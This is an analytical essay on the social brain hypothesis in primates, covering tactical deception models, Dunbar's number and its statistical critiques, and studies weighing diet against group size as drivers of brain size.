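The baboon's scream works only because adults come to the aid of juveniles. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) argued more generally that animals that help only those who help them will refuse to help an obvious cheat, so cheats benefit from hiding what they do.

In their model, individuals meet repeatedly in pairs. Helping costs the helper *c* and gives the partner a benefit *b*. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators, but they help a known cheat by mistake in a proportion *s* of encounters. Honest defectors never help and don't conceal it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they pay a cost *d* to conceal it and succeed with probability *q*. A cooperator therefore helps a deceiver with probability *q* + *s* − *qs*. When nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator,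 the average payoffs are:

- conditional cooperator: *b* − *c*
- honest defector: *bs*
- tactical deceiver: *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d*

McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. A cooperator then earns 1 and an honest defector only 0.3, so open cheating fails. If deception reduces a deceiver's payoff by 0.1 but works 80% of the time, a deceiver earns 1.16 and deceivers spread. They don't spread if it works only half the time, because a deceiver then earns 0.8.

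Successful deceivers eventually replace the cooperators and have nobody left to fool. Honest defectors then do better because they don't have to conceal anything. Deception can last only if it becomes less effective as it becomes more common, perhaps because cooperators learn to spot it. In the simplest version, *q* equals the share of the population who are not deceivers. With the same numbers, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, each with a payoff of 0.35. An honest defector would get 0.15, so open cheating still cannot spread.

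If this is right, species that cooperate in more ways should also deceive more. McNally and Jackson scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They combined Byrne and Whiten's records of deception with newer ones and controlled for shared ancestry, research effort and neocortex ratio. More cooperative species had higher rates of deception, both in the wild and when the data included captive animals. The neocortex ratio no longer had a significant effect.

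McNally and Jackson's comparison doesn't overturn Byrne and Corp's result. For wild animals, the estimated effect of the neocortex was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, which is compatible with no effect or a large one. The cooperation score is also crude, since a species gets the same point whether it shares food daily or has done so a few times. McNally and Jackson call the comparison initial support because almost all the deception records are anecdotes.

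Still, the model gives a good reason to doubt that selection for cooperation produces only honest cooperators. It also answers part of an objection from Dunbar and Shultz, who think Machiavellian behaviour would break groups apart and cannot explain why primates live in them. In the model, deceivers can persist without destroying cooperation. But the model starts with animals that already meet and can help each other, so it doesn't explain why groups form.

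### Shared goals instead of rivalry

Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Cooperation and human cognition*, accept that competition drove the evolution of primate intelligence in general, but think cooperation explains what is special about humans. They call this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that children develop their mental skills by interacting with other people and with the tools and symbols of their culture.

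Moll and Tomasello use "cooperation" to mean that partners commit to a joint goal, take complementary roles, and help each other when needed, rather than just acting at the same time. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest hunt monkeys in groups, and some researchers describe them as drivers, blockers and ambushers. Moll and Tomasello suspect that each chimpanzee simply takes the best position still free. The hunting, like the baboon's scream, can be interpreted in a richer or a simpler way.

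Partners also need joint attention, in which they attend to something together and both know it. If a stranger in a hardware shop points at a bucket, you see the bucket but have no idea what he means, whereas if you and a friend are looking for a bucket and your friend points at one, you understand at once.

Chimpanzees seem to have trouble using information offered to help them. When a person points to the container that holds food, they choose at chance level. When the person instead reaches for the container and fails to get it, they choose correctly, although the two gestures look much alike. Moll and Tomasello explain that a reach reveals what somebody wants, whereas a point is helpful information, which chimpanzees don't expect from anyone near food. Human infants understand pointing by about 14 months. Chimpanzees do much better when they compete for food. Low-ranking chimpanzees go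 for food that a dominant rival cannot see, and take into account whether the rival saw where it was hidden.

Moll and Tomasello think joint attention gives children the notion of a perspective, because a child who looks at something together with an adult can discover that the adult sees it differently. In one set of experiments, infants of 14 and 18 months had to work out which of three objects was new to an adult. They succeeded if they had explored the other two together with her, but not if they had only watched her explore them. These results are good evidence that sharing attention helps infants keep track of what others know, but much weaker evidence about what drove human evolution.

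Dunbar and Shultz object that monkey and ape societies are already cooperative, because their members live together for defence against predators. They also distrust an explanation made for a single species, though they concede that it may describe how human social intelligence came to exceed that of other primates. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* raises the separate problem that the benefits people now get from cooperating cannot explain why our ancestors became so cooperative and those of chimpanzees did not.

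Moll and Tomasello admit they have no detailed answer. They suggest that early humans first became more tolerant of each other, and that selection then favoured the skills needed for joint projects. To support the first step, they cite an experiment in which two chimpanzees had to pull at the same time to get food. Tolerant pairs cooperated much better than intolerant ones. Chimpanzees' cooperation is therefore limited partly by temperament, and it could increase to some extent without any gain in intelligence.

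The two hypotheses are closer than their names suggest, because rivals and partners both have to read each other. Helping someone requires knowing what they are trying to do, and misleading them requires anticipating how they will interpret what they see. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, say that shared goals require especially powerful forms of intention reading. Moll and Tomasello likewise expect both complex competition and complex cooperation to reward an understanding of others' goals and perceptions. Evidence that an animal can read others is therefore not enough to determine whether selection favoured that ability for competition or for cooperation. Yet skill at reading rivals does not automatically make an animal good at reading helpers, since chimpanzees can understand a rival's reach without understanding a helper's point.

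### Byrne's second thoughts

If social demands produced the ability to read minds, the species with the greatest social demands should have it. In 2018, Byrne compared this prediction with the evidence, which did not support it well.

| Animals | Evidence of mentalising | Typical society |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Yes | Groups that split and rejoin |
| Gorillas | Yes | Cohesive groups |
| Some crows and parrots | Yes | Mostly pairs |
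| Elephants | Possible | Groups that split and rejoin |
| Dolphins and other toothed whales | Possible | Groups that split and rejoin, at least in dolphins |
| Spider monkeys | None so far | Groups that split and rejoin |

Group size cannot explain the pattern. Several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape, and the crows and parrots that seem to mentalise rarely form lasting groups larger than a pair.

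Some researchers have tried to rescue the hypothesis by pointing to fission-fusion societies, whose members split into changing parties and meet again later. An animal in such a society must keep track of companions it may not have seen for days. This explanation fits chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins, which have little else obvious in common. But spider monkeys always live this way and have shown no sign of mentalising, while gorillas usually stay together and appear to mentalise like other apes. Byrne adds that one could as easily have predicted the opposite, since reading minds might be most useful to animals that are never apart. Because the explanation was chosen after seeing which species succeed, it deserves less credit than one that predicted them.

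Byrne instead emphasises the technical skill that sets great apes apart from monkeys. He had proposed a technical intelligence hypothesis in 1997, in which the demands of getting and preparing food also stimulate intelligence. He thinks the ability that lets apes learn complicated food preparation also gives them a rough understanding of social behaviour, enough to pass mentalising tests that don't use language. This understanding falls short of the adult human understanding of beliefs. Crows fit the proposal too, as several species use tools or solve mechanical puzzles.

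This proposal, too, is an explanation fitted to a known pattern, and Byrne does not offer it as a complete replacement. He concludes that social life cannot fully explain differences in animal intelligence, though nobody has shown that its demands are trivial. Researchers disagree about what would refute the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. If the mostly solitary orang-utan outperforms the highly social baboon, some will count that as a refutation, and others will say that apes and monkeys are too different to compare. Byrne thinks the most useful advance would be a reliable measure of how hard a problem is, whether the problem is preparing food or winning an ally.

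## How did Dunbar get from brain size to groups of 150?

Dunbar used group size as a crude measure of how hard an animal's social life is, because primatologists had already recorded it for many species. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, Dunbar (1992) proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can keep track of. A group that grows past this limit becomes unstable and begins to split.

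Dunbar's data suggested that the overload arises from keeping track of relationships within grooming cliques, small sets of close companions who groom one another a great deal and take one another's side in fights. This is a smaller task than following every pair in the group, since a group of *n* animals contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for 50 animals and 11,175 for 150. Animals in larger groups suffer more harassment, so they need their allies more and spend more time grooming them. Dunbar concluded that primates form large groups by joining cliques together. Kudo and Dunbar later confirmed, in *Neocortex size and social network size in primates*, that clique size rises with both neocortex size and group size.

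Dunbar thinks the limit on group size comes from the difficulty of using what one knows about relationships, presumably for tasks such as working out how an ally will react to a quarrel with its sister. He does not think memory sets the limit, since people can put names to about 2,000 faces, far more than the number of relationships they keep up (*The Social Brain Hypothesis*, 1998).

The habitat then turns this limit into a selection pressure. Suppose a species' neocortex can support groups of 20, but only groups of 40 are safe from predators on the nearby savanna. The species cannot settle there unless it evolves a larger neocortex. So in Dunbar's theory, ecology affects brain size through the group size a habitat requires.

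### Thirty-six genera and one equation

Dunbar took his brain measurements from a collection that Heinz Stephan and two colleagues had published in 1981. It gave him 36 genera, or sets of closely related species, from lemurs to apes. He compared their relative neocortex size with their average group size and with several measures of how hard they must work for food: the share of fruit in the diet, the size of the home range, the distance travelled in a day, and the extent to which they must extract food from shells, bark or nests. Neocortex size rose with group size but was not correlated with any of the ecological measures. Dunbar took this as evidence for the social theory and against the ecological ones.

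Dunbar's comparison of group size and diet was not quite even, because group size is easier to measure. He acknowledged that nobody had an objective measure of how extractive a diet is, so he had to sort species into four rough categories. Such a rough measure can hide a real effect of diet, and later studies disagree about diet.

In *Neocortex size and group size in primates*, Dunbar successfully used the link between neocortex size and group size to predict the group sizes of 15 monkey species outside the original sample. But he had no neocortex measurements for these species, so he estimated neocortex size from total brain volume. The test therefore could not show that the neocortex matters more than the rest of the brain.

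The equation appears in Dunbar (1993), *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*:

log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

The line accounts for 76% of the variation in group size among the 36 genera. On this line, a neocortex ratio only 23% higher goes with a group twice as large.

The human brain in Stephan's collection has a volume of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, of which 1,006.5 are neocortex. Dividing 1,006.5 by the remaining 245.3 gives a ratio of about 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying that by 3.389 gives 2.077, adding 0.093 gives 2.170, and 10 to the power of 2.170 is about 148. Dunbar's own figure is 147.8, with a 95% interval of 100 to 231. It is usually rounded to 150 and called "Dunbar's number".

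For chimpanzees, whose ratio is about 3.2, the same equation predicts groups of 65, and Dunbar put their actual average at 53.5. It does much worse for orang-utans, whose ratio of 2.99 gives a predicted group size of 51, although they live mostly alone. Dunbar's explanation is that the brain sets an upper limit on group size and a thin food supply can keep a species well below it. This is reasonable, but it means that small groups can never be evidence against the theory.

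Dunbar fitted the line to average group sizes, even though his hypothesis is that the brain sets an upper limit. He argues that a primate group grows until it splits, so the largest groups on record are already breaking up, and the average is a better guide to the group size a species can sustain.

Dunbar also knew that the human ratio is higher than that of any species used to fit the line, and that statisticians discourage extrapolating beyond the data. He called the exercise exploratory. Using other measures of neocortex size, he got estimates of human group size between 108 and 249.

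### The search for groups of 148

To check the prediction, Dunbar looked at hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, because the human brain reached its present size long before anyone lived in a city. These people belong to several groups at once. Their overnight camps averaged about 38 people and their tribes about 1,155. Villages and clans fell in between, averaging 148.4 people in the nine societies with good counts.

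The match is very close, but Dunbar was looking for human groups of about the predicted size, because anthropologists disagree about which human group corresponds to a monkey troop. In 1998 he called this the "converse strategy" and conceded that it is easy to "play the numerologist" by finding groups that fit a favoured number.

Dunbar's predicted range was likely to match some human group size even if his equation did not apply to people. In his later work he describes human society as a series of layers, each about three times as large as the one inside it: roughly 5, 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 people. The top of his predicted range, 231, is 2.3 times the bottom. A range this wide, placed at random, would contain one of the layers about three times in four.

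Dunbar's average also depends on which groups he chose within the middle level. The Mae Enga of New Guinea, for example, have sub-clans of about 90 people within clans of about 350. Dunbar used the sub-clans, and he notes that using the clans instead would have raised his average to 177.

Dunbar had a reason besides size for choosing the middle level. As he reads the ethnographies, its members know one another personally and can call on one another in a fight, much like the members of a primate group. But he already knew the predicted number when he made this judgement. The test would be much better if someone who didn't know the prediction chose the groups.

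He also lists modern groups. Hutterite farming communities in North America average 107 people and split when they reach about 150. Twentieth-century army companies average 180. Dunbar (2020), in *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, adds studies of personal networks, whose averages range from 78 to 250 people, with an overall mean of about 154. Some of these samples are very large, and their agreement seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

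However, they do not all count the same thing. One study counts everyone in the households that receive a person's Christmas cards, and others count phone contacts or Facebook friends. The result can also depend on where the researchers stop counting. In one experiment, 40 people read about 500 fictitious strangers around the world and for each one named an acquaintance who might be able to pass on a message. They named 134 acquaintances on average, but the researchers estimated that the total would have levelled off at about 250 if the list had been longer. Dunbar reported both figures in 1993, and his 2020 table gives 134 for experiments of this kind.

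Personal networks also differ from the groups in the primate data, which are mostly sets of animals that live together. Two friends may each know 150 people but have only a few acquaintances in common.

Many researchers now treat the number 150 as established. In *Reflecting on Dunbar’s numbers*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 906 people how they divide their energy among circles of 5, 15 and 150 relationships. The answers can show how people differ, but they aren't evidence for a limit of 150, because the researchers put that figure in the question.

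### Sixteen people, or five hundred

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation with more species and with methods that allow for shared ancestry. They had neocortex measurements for 71 species and whole-brain measurements for up to 142. They fitted the data in two ways:

- Bayesian models, which combine the data with prior assumptions about what values are plausible, gave average human groups of 69 to 109, depending on the brain measure. The 95% intervals ran from as low as 4 to as high as 520.
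- Generalised least squares, an extension of ordinary line-fitting, gave 16 to 42, with intervals from as low as 2 to as high as 336.

The model that Lindenfors and colleagues considered the best test of Dunbar's idea gave a human group size of 69, with an interval of 4 to 292. That interval includes 150, so the analysis does not prove Dunbar's number wrong, but it also includes 20 and 250. The researchers conclude that nobody can derive a limit on human group size from primate brains.

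They also doubt that such a limit would apply to people at all. They draw on *Dunbar's Number*, in which Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon object that Dunbar ignores the customs and institutions people use to make up for the limits of their brains. Dunbar had partly anticipated this objection in 1993, when he noted that language lets people agree on how to treat anyone who wears a clerical collar or a sheriff's badge, so they can deal with strangers by type. He thought the larger societies this makes possible were less cohesive.

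### The ape line

Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy*, and Dunbar alone, in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, replied that primates fall along four separate lines, called grades. An ape needs a larger neocortex than a monkey to live in a group of the same size. A single line through all the species is therefore too shallow and predicts groups that are too small at the upper end, where humans are. On this view, we should predict human group size from the line for apes.

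They also object to ordinary regression, which assumes that the brain measurements contain no error. They prefer reduced major axis regression, which allows for error in both measurements and produces a steeper line. Dunbar had used it in 1993. The choice makes a large difference:

| Species and method | Slope | Predicted human group |
|---|---|---|
| All primates, ordinary regression | 2.44 | 82 |
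| All primates, reduced major axis | 3.11 | 132 or 139 (the two replies differ) |
| Apes and humans, ordinary regression | 5.11 | 152 |
| Apes only, ordinary regression | 4.97 | 140 |

Dunbar and Shultz have a reasonable objection to the single line. The lowest estimate from Lindenfors and colleagues is 16, and a third of all other primate species have a larger average group than that. This suggests that something is wrong with that model, but the ape line is a poor replacement for it.

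The figure of 152 comes from a line fitted to apes and humans together, so the observed human average, which Dunbar puts at 154, helped determine the prediction. Without humans the prediction is 140, which is still close, but it rests on only four genera: gibbons, gorillas, orang-utans and chimpanzees. A line fitted to four points leaves a lot of room for error, especially when it has to extend well beyond them. The published slope and fit, combined with the neocortex ratios from 1993, give a standard 95% range for a new species of roughly 25 to 800, which is hardly more useful than the ranges it was meant to replace.

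Even those four points depend on definitions. Orang-utans were an exception to the line in 1993, but Dunbar later counted everyone in a local orang-utan community as one group, and they now help support it. In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, he uses two values for chimpanzees, 32 and 59. With a slightly different measure of the neocortex, he also places chimpanzees in a different grade from gorillas and gibbons, and says that the grades have little to do with ancestry. If he is right, it is unclear whether an ape line exists or why humans would belong on it.

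Dunbar and Shultz write that all similar analyses since 1993 have used the ape equation, but the 1993 paper calculated its original prediction, a group size of 147.8, from all 36 primate genera.

Dunbar also objects that Lindenfors and colleagues reported the range for individual cases, when only the average for humans matters. For the all-primate line, Dunbar and Shultz put the range for individual cases at 26 to 251 and the range for the average at 55 to 120. But each point on the graph is already the average for a species or genus, so the scatter around the line shows how much those averages vary. The narrower range would be right for the mean of many imaginary species that all had a ratio of 4.1. The wider range is the right one for humans, because they are a single species and could lie as far from the line as any other.

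### If the number fails

Primates could have evolved a large neocortex because of group life even if humans have no natural group limit of 150, or none that anyone can work out from their brains. A trend can be clear across dozens of species but too loose to predict group size in any one of them, particularly one with an unusually large brain. Language and institutions may also have let humans exceed an earlier limit, after social life had already enlarged their ancestors' brains.

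Dunbar insists that whether brain size limits group size is a separate question from why primates evolved large brains. Even if their brains had grown only because their bodies did, he argues, brain size might still limit the size of their groups. So a correct prediction of 150 would not have shown that social life drove brain growth.

His theory of language is much more exposed. It starts from an equation for monkeys and apes that live in stable groups:

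percentage of the day spent grooming = 0.287 × group size − 0.772

For a group of 148, grooming would take 42% of the day, more than twice what any other primate population spends. Dunbar therefore proposed that language evolved as a less time-consuming form of grooming, since people can talk to several companions at once and work while they talk. But if the human group size is 69, the estimate that Lindenfors and colleagues trust most, grooming would take only 19% of the day. The most sociable baboons on record spend about that much, so our ancestors could have held their groups together by grooming alone.

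## Does social life predict primate brain size once diet and ancestry are counted?

Dunbar's 1992 comparison favoured group size over diet, but it covered only 36 genera and did not account for shared ancestry. Researchers now have brain measurements for well over a hundred primate species, and most use phylogenetic comparative methods, but whether group size or diet better explains brain size is still unsettled.

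Alex DeCasien notes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (2017) that two earlier studies disagreed about which primates have the largest brains relative to body size. One found that they were monogamous species, while the other found that they were species whose groups contain several breeding males and females. Both teams presented their result as support for the social brain hypothesis, which was possible only because nobody had defined beforehand which kind of society is more complex.

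DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham then compared more than 140 species, allowing for body size and ancestry. Diet explained the differences in brain size, but mating system and group size did not. WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains* (2017) reports that fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters. It gives the example of spider monkeys and howler monkeys, which live in the same rainforests in groups of about ten. Howlers eat leaves, while spider monkeys search for ripe fruit and have bigger brains. However, the two may also differ in their social lives, because spider monkeys split into small parties and rejoin, which some researchers think is socially demanding.

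DeCasien offers two explanations for the link between diet and brain size, and both predict the same correlation. Fruit may take more thought to find and open than leaves do, in which case foraging is a rival to social life as a selection pressure. Or fruit may simply help an animal to fuel a large brain, in which case diet only sets a limit on brain size and the pressure could still have been social.

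Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, analysed two collections of brain measurements. They found that brain size correlated with diet, home range and whether a species is active by day or night, but that group size had little effect. Their results differed between the two collections, even when they used the same species and predictors. They concluded that such correlations are a doubtful guide to why large brains evolved.

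### Room for both

Chambers and colleagues compared many combinations of predictors for 83 primate species. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra variables. Lower scores are better, and they treated a gap of more than 6 as strong evidence. The best purely social model scored −184 and the best purely ecological one −191. A model of life history, measured by the lengths of gestation, nursing and life, scored −201. The best model overall scored −209 and combined life history with group size and the number of food types a species eats.

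Group size therefore helped predict brain size, but only slightly. The estimate implies that a species with groups twice as large has a brain about 3% larger, and a model without group size scored almost as well.

For the neocortex, which Chambers and colleagues had for 52 species, the best model contained diet, home range and life history but no social measure. Unexpectedly, fruit-eaters had a smaller neocortex than leaf-eaters. The published neocortex models do not list body size or the rest of the brain as a predictor, so they may describe absolute size, and leaf-eating primates tend to have large bodies. Without knowing whether the result describes absolute or relative size, I would not treat it as evidence either way.

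The same team found no support for the social brain hypothesis among 85 species of carnivore. Bears and the weasel family have evolved larger brains much as dogs have, although few of their species live in groups. This shows that mammals can evolve larger brains without complex societies, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis for primates.

Grabowski and colleagues studied 128 primate species with their model of gradual adaptation. Their best model included diet, mating system and group size, which together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Since body size accounts for about 80% of the total variation, these three factors account for roughly 6% of it.

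Mating system had the clearest effect. In some species each male's range overlaps those of several females who live apart, while in others several males and females live and mate together. Among primates that don't specialise in leaves, a lineage that had lived in these mixed groups for the evolutionary tree's whole 73 million years should have a brain about three times as large as one whose females had lived apart (2.3 to 4 times, within one standard error). But one of the main shifts between these systems happened near the origin of monkeys and apes, and other changes in that lineage could also have contributed to the difference.

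Among species in which several males and females mate together, a switch to leaves reduced expected brain size by almost half. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 12% to 70% within one standard error. Grabowski and colleagues think leaf-eating shrinks brains, perhaps because a large gut uses energy. They favor this explanation over the idea that fruit-eating enlarges brains.

Doubling group size had a small negative effect, reducing brain size by 2.7% over the same 73 million years. The effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. Among monkeys and apes, the best model did not include group size.

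| Study | Species | Brain measure | Diet and ecology | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCasien, Williams and Higham | Over 140 | Whole brain | Larger in fruit-eaters | No effect found |
| Powell and colleagues | 99 | Whole brain | Diet, home range, activity period | Little effect |
| Chambers and colleagues | 83 | Whole brain | Larger with a broader diet | Small positive effect |
| Chambers and colleagues | 52 | Neocortex | Diet and home range | Not in the best model |
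| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 | Whole brain | Smaller in leaf-eaters | Small negative effect |

Group size predicts brain size poorly in this table, but it is only one measure of social life. If mating system also counts as social, the findings of Grabowski and colleagues support the social brain hypothesis, though they depend on what else is in the model. Among monkeys and apes, groups with one male and several females are associated with the fastest brain growth when the model includes diet. When the model leaves diet out, a switch to such groups from ones with several breeding males is associated with a 48% decrease.

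### Sixty-three models of forty species

Wartel and colleagues examined this dependence systematically in 40 species with complete data. They considered six possible predictors: the number of females in a group, the number of males, the age at which females mature, lifespan, the rate of innovation, and the share of fruit in the diet. Each predictor can be included or left out, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 models with at least one predictor. Each predictor appears in 2⁵ = 32 of them. The team fitted all 63 models to whole-brain size and then to neocortex size, always allowing for body weight and ancestry.

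| Predictor | Whole brain: significant in | Neocortex: significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Number of females | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Number of males | 2 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Fruit in diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Female age at maturity | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The number of females was a significant predictor in all 32 models of neocortex size but in only 4 of the 32 models of whole-brain size. The pattern for fruit in the diet was almost the reverse. Whether a researcher concludes from these 40 species that brains evolved for social life or for finding fruit therefore depends on whether they measure the neocortex or the whole brain.

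For whole-brain size, the *p*-value for the number of females also depended on the other variables in the model, ranging from 0.017 to 0.54. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant.) It varied partly because groups with many females also tend to have many males. In the best whole-brain model, doubling the number of females goes with a brain about 8% larger if the number of males stays the same, while doubling the number of males goes with a brain about 6% smaller. Doubling the whole group therefore goes with a difference in brain size of only about 1%, even though the result for females is significant.

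A control variable may also be a consequence of brain size. If group life favours large brains, and large brains take a long time to grow, then holding age at maturity constant will remove part of the effect of group life. If late maturity instead came first and made large brains possible, leaving it out could overstate that effect. Whether to include age at maturity therefore depends on which causal account the researcher already believes.

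Wartel and colleagues also reran the 2017 analysis by DeCasien, Williams and Higham with different data. Fruit-eating no longer had a significant effect on brain size when they pooled data on the predictors from several sources. Group size became significant when they replaced brain volumes estimated from skulls with direct brain measurements. Skulls are available for many more species, but they also hold fluid and membranes, and the body weights paired with them often come from different populations.

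*Whatever you want* concludes that the evidence gives no reason to favour any one of these hypotheses. That is a fair verdict on the literature, but the paper's own results are more consistent than its title suggests. The *p*-value for fruit never rose above 0.061 for the whole brain, and the *p*-value for the number of females never rose above 0.015 for the neocortex. The 32 models all use the same animals, so they are not independent confirmations. Still, in this sample fruit is fairly reliably associated with whole-brain size, and the number of females with neocortex size. Dunbar and Shultz propose an explanation for this pattern.

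### Limits and causes

*Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) covers 44 studies and reports a significant link between social measures and relative brain size in only 7 of 15 cases. This result is hard to reconcile with Dunbar's 2024 count, in which all but five of more than 50 published analyses show that brain size predicts group size. He wrote that the exceptions share a set of statistical mistakes.

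Shultz and Dunbar first reply that the contrary findings reflect limits on brain size, such as a species' energy supply, rather than its causes. They argue that a study that controls for body size measures the burden of supplying a brain with energy, so it finds that diet matters. They would look at the brain's absolute size or at the neocortex to learn what the brain is for.

The 44 studies fit this argument quite well. Leaf-eating was associated with small relative brain size in 6 of 7 studies. Social measures were associated with the neocortex ratio in all 6 studies that tested them, but ecological measures were in only 1 of 5. However, many studies of the neocortex reuse the Stephan collection, so the six positive results are much weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. Shultz and Dunbar themselves advise caution for this reason.

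Limits do differ from causes, but diet could be both. If fruit-eaters need better memories, their diet is a cause of large brains, and it would produce the same correlation between diet and brain size as a limit would. Absolute brain size is also a problematic measure. A gorilla has a larger brain than a baboon partly because it has a larger body, so anything that made gorillas big would seem to explain their intelligence.

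Dunbar adds that the contrary studies ask what limits brain size, when they should ask what limits group size. In ordinary regression this makes less difference than it sounds. With three variables, the correlation between brain size (*b*) and group size (*g*) when diet (*d*) stays constant is

(*r*_bg − *r*_bd × *r*_gd) / √((1 − *r*_bd²)(1 − *r*_gd²))

Swapping *b* (brain size) and *g* (group size) leaves the formula unchanged, so if group size does not help to predict brain size once diet is in the model, brain size will not help to predict group size either. The two results can differ only if the models control for different variables or account for ancestry differently.

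### Pooled grades

The second reply is that the contrary studies pool separate grades, an objection Dunbar and Shultz also raised about predictions of human group size. Suppose monkeys with brains of 1, 2 and 3 units live in groups of 10, 20 and 30, while apes need brains of 3, 4 and 5 units for the same group sizes. Within each set, group size rises by 10 for each extra unit of brain. A single line fitted through all six species rises by only 4 per unit, less than half as much.

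This can certainly happen, but phylogenetic methods already deal with part of it because they let related species deviate from the line together. If all apes need more brain than monkeys do, the method treats much of that difference as shared ancestry. Grabowski and colleagues also used a program to search the family tree for places where brain size had shifted relative to body size, and found one near the origin of monkeys and apes and another in the family of marmosets and tamarins. A model with these shifts and group size fitted no better than the one with diet and mating system. This is only a partial test, because Dunbar's grades concern brain size relative to group size, not body size.

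The reply is strongest if the grades cut across families, as Dunbar says they do. But then researchers must assign each species to a grade without considering how well it fits the line. Dunbar and Shultz would have a much better case if they assigned the grades from another feature of the animals and then predicted group sizes for species they had not yet examined.

### Which way the arrows point

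The third reply is that regression is the wrong tool. Dunbar prefers path analysis, which represents a causal theory as a diagram of arrows and checks whether the correlations fit it. He cites four path analyses and says they all show that group size selects for large brains, which then require a better diet. He calls the analyses independent, although he and Shultz wrote at least two of them.

Path analysis can reject some causal diagrams. If group size and diet each enlarged the brain and had no other connection, they should not correlate with each other, so a correlation between them would rule out that diagram. But path analysis often cannot show which end of a chain came first. Suppose group size and brain size correlate at 0.6, and brain size and diet at 0.5. Dunbar's chain, from group size to brain size to diet, predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between group size and diet.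 The reverse chain, in which a better diet allows a larger brain and the larger brain allows larger groups, predicts the same correlation, as does a theory in which large brains lead separately to larger groups and a better diet. In all three, the correlation between group size and diet vanishes when brain size is held constant, so these data cannot distinguish them.

In their 2022 analysis, Shultz and Dunbar predicted each variable from all the others, kept the best model for each, and drew an arrow wherever they found an association, rather than starting with competing diagrams. Group size and brain size predicted each other, so the arrows between them ran both ways. Fruit-eating, body size and group size were among the best predictors of whole-brain size. This result does not show that diet is a consequence of brain size.

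Dunbar and Shultz's better argument for the social brain hypothesis is about timing. Stable groups appeared when primates became active by day, whereas using tools and extracting hidden foods are found in only a few lineages, mostly recent ones. Stable groups therefore seem to have come before sophisticated foraging. But this argument leaves out fruit, which Grabowski and colleagues think the ancestors of monkeys and apes probably already ate. If so, fruit-eating is old enough to have contributed to larger brains from the beginning. Dunbar and Shultz acknowledged in 2017 that virtually all the evidence in this field is correlational and that causes are hard to test.

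### Do brains lag behind bodies?

Correlations do not show which trait changed first, so evidence about the order of changes could help. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, looks for such evidence by revisiting the old idea that body size increases first and brain size takes time to catch up. Suppose two species split recently and one is now twice as heavy as the other. Its brain should be about 1.5 times as large. If it is only 1.2 times as large, the brain may be lagging. If so, pairs that split longer ago should show a smaller shortfall.

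Deaner and Nunn tested for this lag in 1999 and found none. Dunbar used the same brain data, which contain 31 pairs of living species, with newer genetic estimates of when each pair split. His main regressions have 23 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 25 pairs. Older pairs had relatively larger brains, and age explained about 20% of the variation (*p* = 0.013, testing only the predicted direction). A lag also predicts that the youngest pairs start with a shortfall, and the estimate was in that direction but not significant.

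Dunbar then fitted a reduced major axis, the steeper kind of line he also prefers for predicting group size. It showed a larger initial shortfall and a faster recovery, and he took the difference between the two lines as a sign of hidden grades. But any weak relationship would produce such a difference, because the slope of a reduced major axis is the ordinary slope divided by the correlation. With the original dates the correlation was only 0.10, so the new line had to be about ten times as steep.

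To find the grades, he used a clustering program to group the pairs by their distance from a line. This gave five grades, one containing only humans and chimpanzees. Taking the grades into account raised the variation explained from 20% to 89%. Much of that improvement comes from the sorting itself, because cutting any shapeless cloud of points into parallel diagonal strips leaves the points in each strip close to a diagonal line.

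The result for group size doesn't depend on the grades. In each pair, the species that lived in larger groups also tended to have a larger brain for its body, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for fruit. This is respectable evidence for a social link, but the sample is small and the measure is relative brain size, which Dunbar says reflects the burden a brain places on the body.

He also tested all six possible orders in which group size, brain size and body size might influence one another. Only one was significant, in which larger groups led to larger brains and larger brains then led to larger bodies (*p* = 0.028). One result at that level is not very surprising among six tests, and it cannot establish the causal order because the test assumes it. The analysis also left out diet, so it cannot show that diet came later.

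The favoured order is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It has bodies growing because brains did, but the lag implies that bodies grew first. Dunbar suggests that larger bodies came first because they are easier to evolve, and that the energy they saved later supported larger brains. That may be right, but it differs from the order his test selected.

### What a larger brain is evidence of

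Both sides treat brain size as a sign of how much thinking a species does. In *Understanding the human brain*, DeCasien, Barton and Higham argue that the same increase in relative brain size can mean different things in different lineages. Relative brain size increased in human ancestors because their brains grew faster than their bodies, but in marmosets and tamarins because their bodies shrank faster than their brains. Researchers who classify both groups as "large-brained" may therefore look for a common cause where there is none.

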